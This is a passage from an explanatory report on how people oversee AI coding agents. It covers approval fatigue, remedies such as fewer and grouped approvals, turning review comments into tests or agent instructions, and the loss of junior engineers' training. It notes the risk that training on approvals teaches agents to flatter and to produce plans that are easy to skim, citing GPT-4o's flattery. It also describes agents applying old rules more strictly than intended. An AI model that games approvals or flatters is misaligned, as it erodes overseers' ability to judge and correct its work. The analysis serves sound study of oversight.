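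Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that tiredness is only part of the reason. The engineer is trying to finish her own task while judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can follow, so she relies on shortcuts. They cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code which passed its tests was correct. The engineer also risks losing her skills because she does less of the work herself.

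Training could then make the problem worse. If the agent's developers treat each approval as a sign of success, the next version will learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make it easier to approve without thinking. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o, whose flattery OpenAI suspects came partly from user ratings.

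Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. The second is that better explanations will help. They reply that tired people don't read explanations closely and that the explanations can be wrong. The third is that well-aligned systems won't need oversight. They reply that training that relies on the approvals of inattentive people can't be trusted to produce such systems.

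Older research on automation supports the first steps of the argument well. The training loop is a plausible risk, but those making the argument do not claim that anyone has measured it. Silent approvals doubled among the reviewers He and colleagues studied. The reviewers may have had approval fatigue, or they may have had nothing to add after an AI reviewer had commented. The company's records aren't enough to tell which.

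Many proposed remedies reduce the number of decisions instead of asking people to concentrate harder. A company can let agents take harmless steps without approval and group related steps into one review. It can also give reviewers breaks and stop rewarding them for the number of changes they clear. Asking for fewer approvals means trusting the agent with more, so the company has to decide carefully which steps are harmless.

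### Turning a comment into a lasting correction

The senior engineer's comment about payment references fixes one change. Her team can use it in three other ways:

| Use | In the payment example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A simulated bank takes the money and then loses the connection; the test fails if the shop charges twice | Catches only this kind of failure |
| Written instruction | "Every retry must reuse the original payment reference", in a file that agents read before they write or review code | An agent may ignore it or apply it too widely |
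| Training data | The first version of the code, the comment and the corrected version, stored together | One example has little effect, and someone has to retrain the model |

A test is the most dependable form of feedback because it runs on every later change, whoever wrote it. Many comments can't become tests, though, such as those about whether a feature is worth having, which no simple program can check.

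Written instructions can cover more of these cases. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents to the questions on AI review had used or seen instructions written for a particular team or codebase, and 25% had seen people's review feedback incorporated into the instructions. Some teams give the same instructions to the agents that write code and the agents that review it, which may prevent errors before review. But 17% said that at least half the time the AI repeated a mistake it had been instructed to avoid. One engineer also found that agents applied old decisions more strictly than anyone had intended. As with the temporary refund policy for the stranded ferry passengers, someone needs to be responsible for removing an instruction when it no longer applies.

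Developers can train a model on reviewers' comments paired with the edits that followed, so that it learns to generate edits from comments. Rahman and colleagues cite a study at Google in which edits generated by machine learning addressed 7.5% of reviewers' comments. As with overrides, a comment that gives a reason is more useful than one that only says to fix line 40.

### Where the next senior engineers will come from

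The engineer who remembered the bank's lost connections probably learned about them when something went wrong. Junior engineers have traditionally learned such things by writing small changes, reading reviewers' comments and fixing what they broke. If AI agents write those changes, a company gets them sooner and more cheaply, but its junior engineers may lose that training.

Newman and colleagues' survey shows early signs of this. Besides the 62% who found reviews less like mentoring, half said code review was now less valuable for learning new ways to program, and 28% disagreed. One senior engineer felt like "a pass through back to these LLMs", because code authors handed the review comments to their agents. However, respondents were divided on whether review had become less useful for understanding the code. Only 8% had begun reviewing after AI-written code arrived, so the survey provides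 little evidence of how well people learn the job when they start with AI-written code.

A shortage of senior engineers would be slow to appear. Suppose a company has 20 senior engineers and loses 10% of them each year, a junior takes five years to replace one, and the company stops hiring juniors today. For five years, the juniors already in training replace the seniors who leave, and the policy seems to do no harm. After ten years, about 12 senior engineers are left. If the company then starts hiring juniors again, the first of them will take another five years to be ready.

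One company can avoid this by hiring experienced people from others, but an industry can't if every company does the same. The forecast could still be wrong. Future experts may need to know less about individual lines of code and more about design, and junior engineers may learn quickly by asking an AI to explain unfamiliar code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 79% of those who answered questions about their own use of AI for review already used it to understand changes or guide their reading. Nobody yet knows whether this develops the judgement needed to spot an error such as a double charge.

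Companies can keep some of the old training without taking much of senior engineers' time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that people regularly do their underlying task without AI. A junior engineer could also review five changes a week before seeing anyone else's comments, then spend ten minutes on each comparing findings with a senior colleague. That would take 50 minutes of the senior engineer's week, about 3% of the 25 hours she already spends on review, and the junior's independent reading might catch something she had missed.
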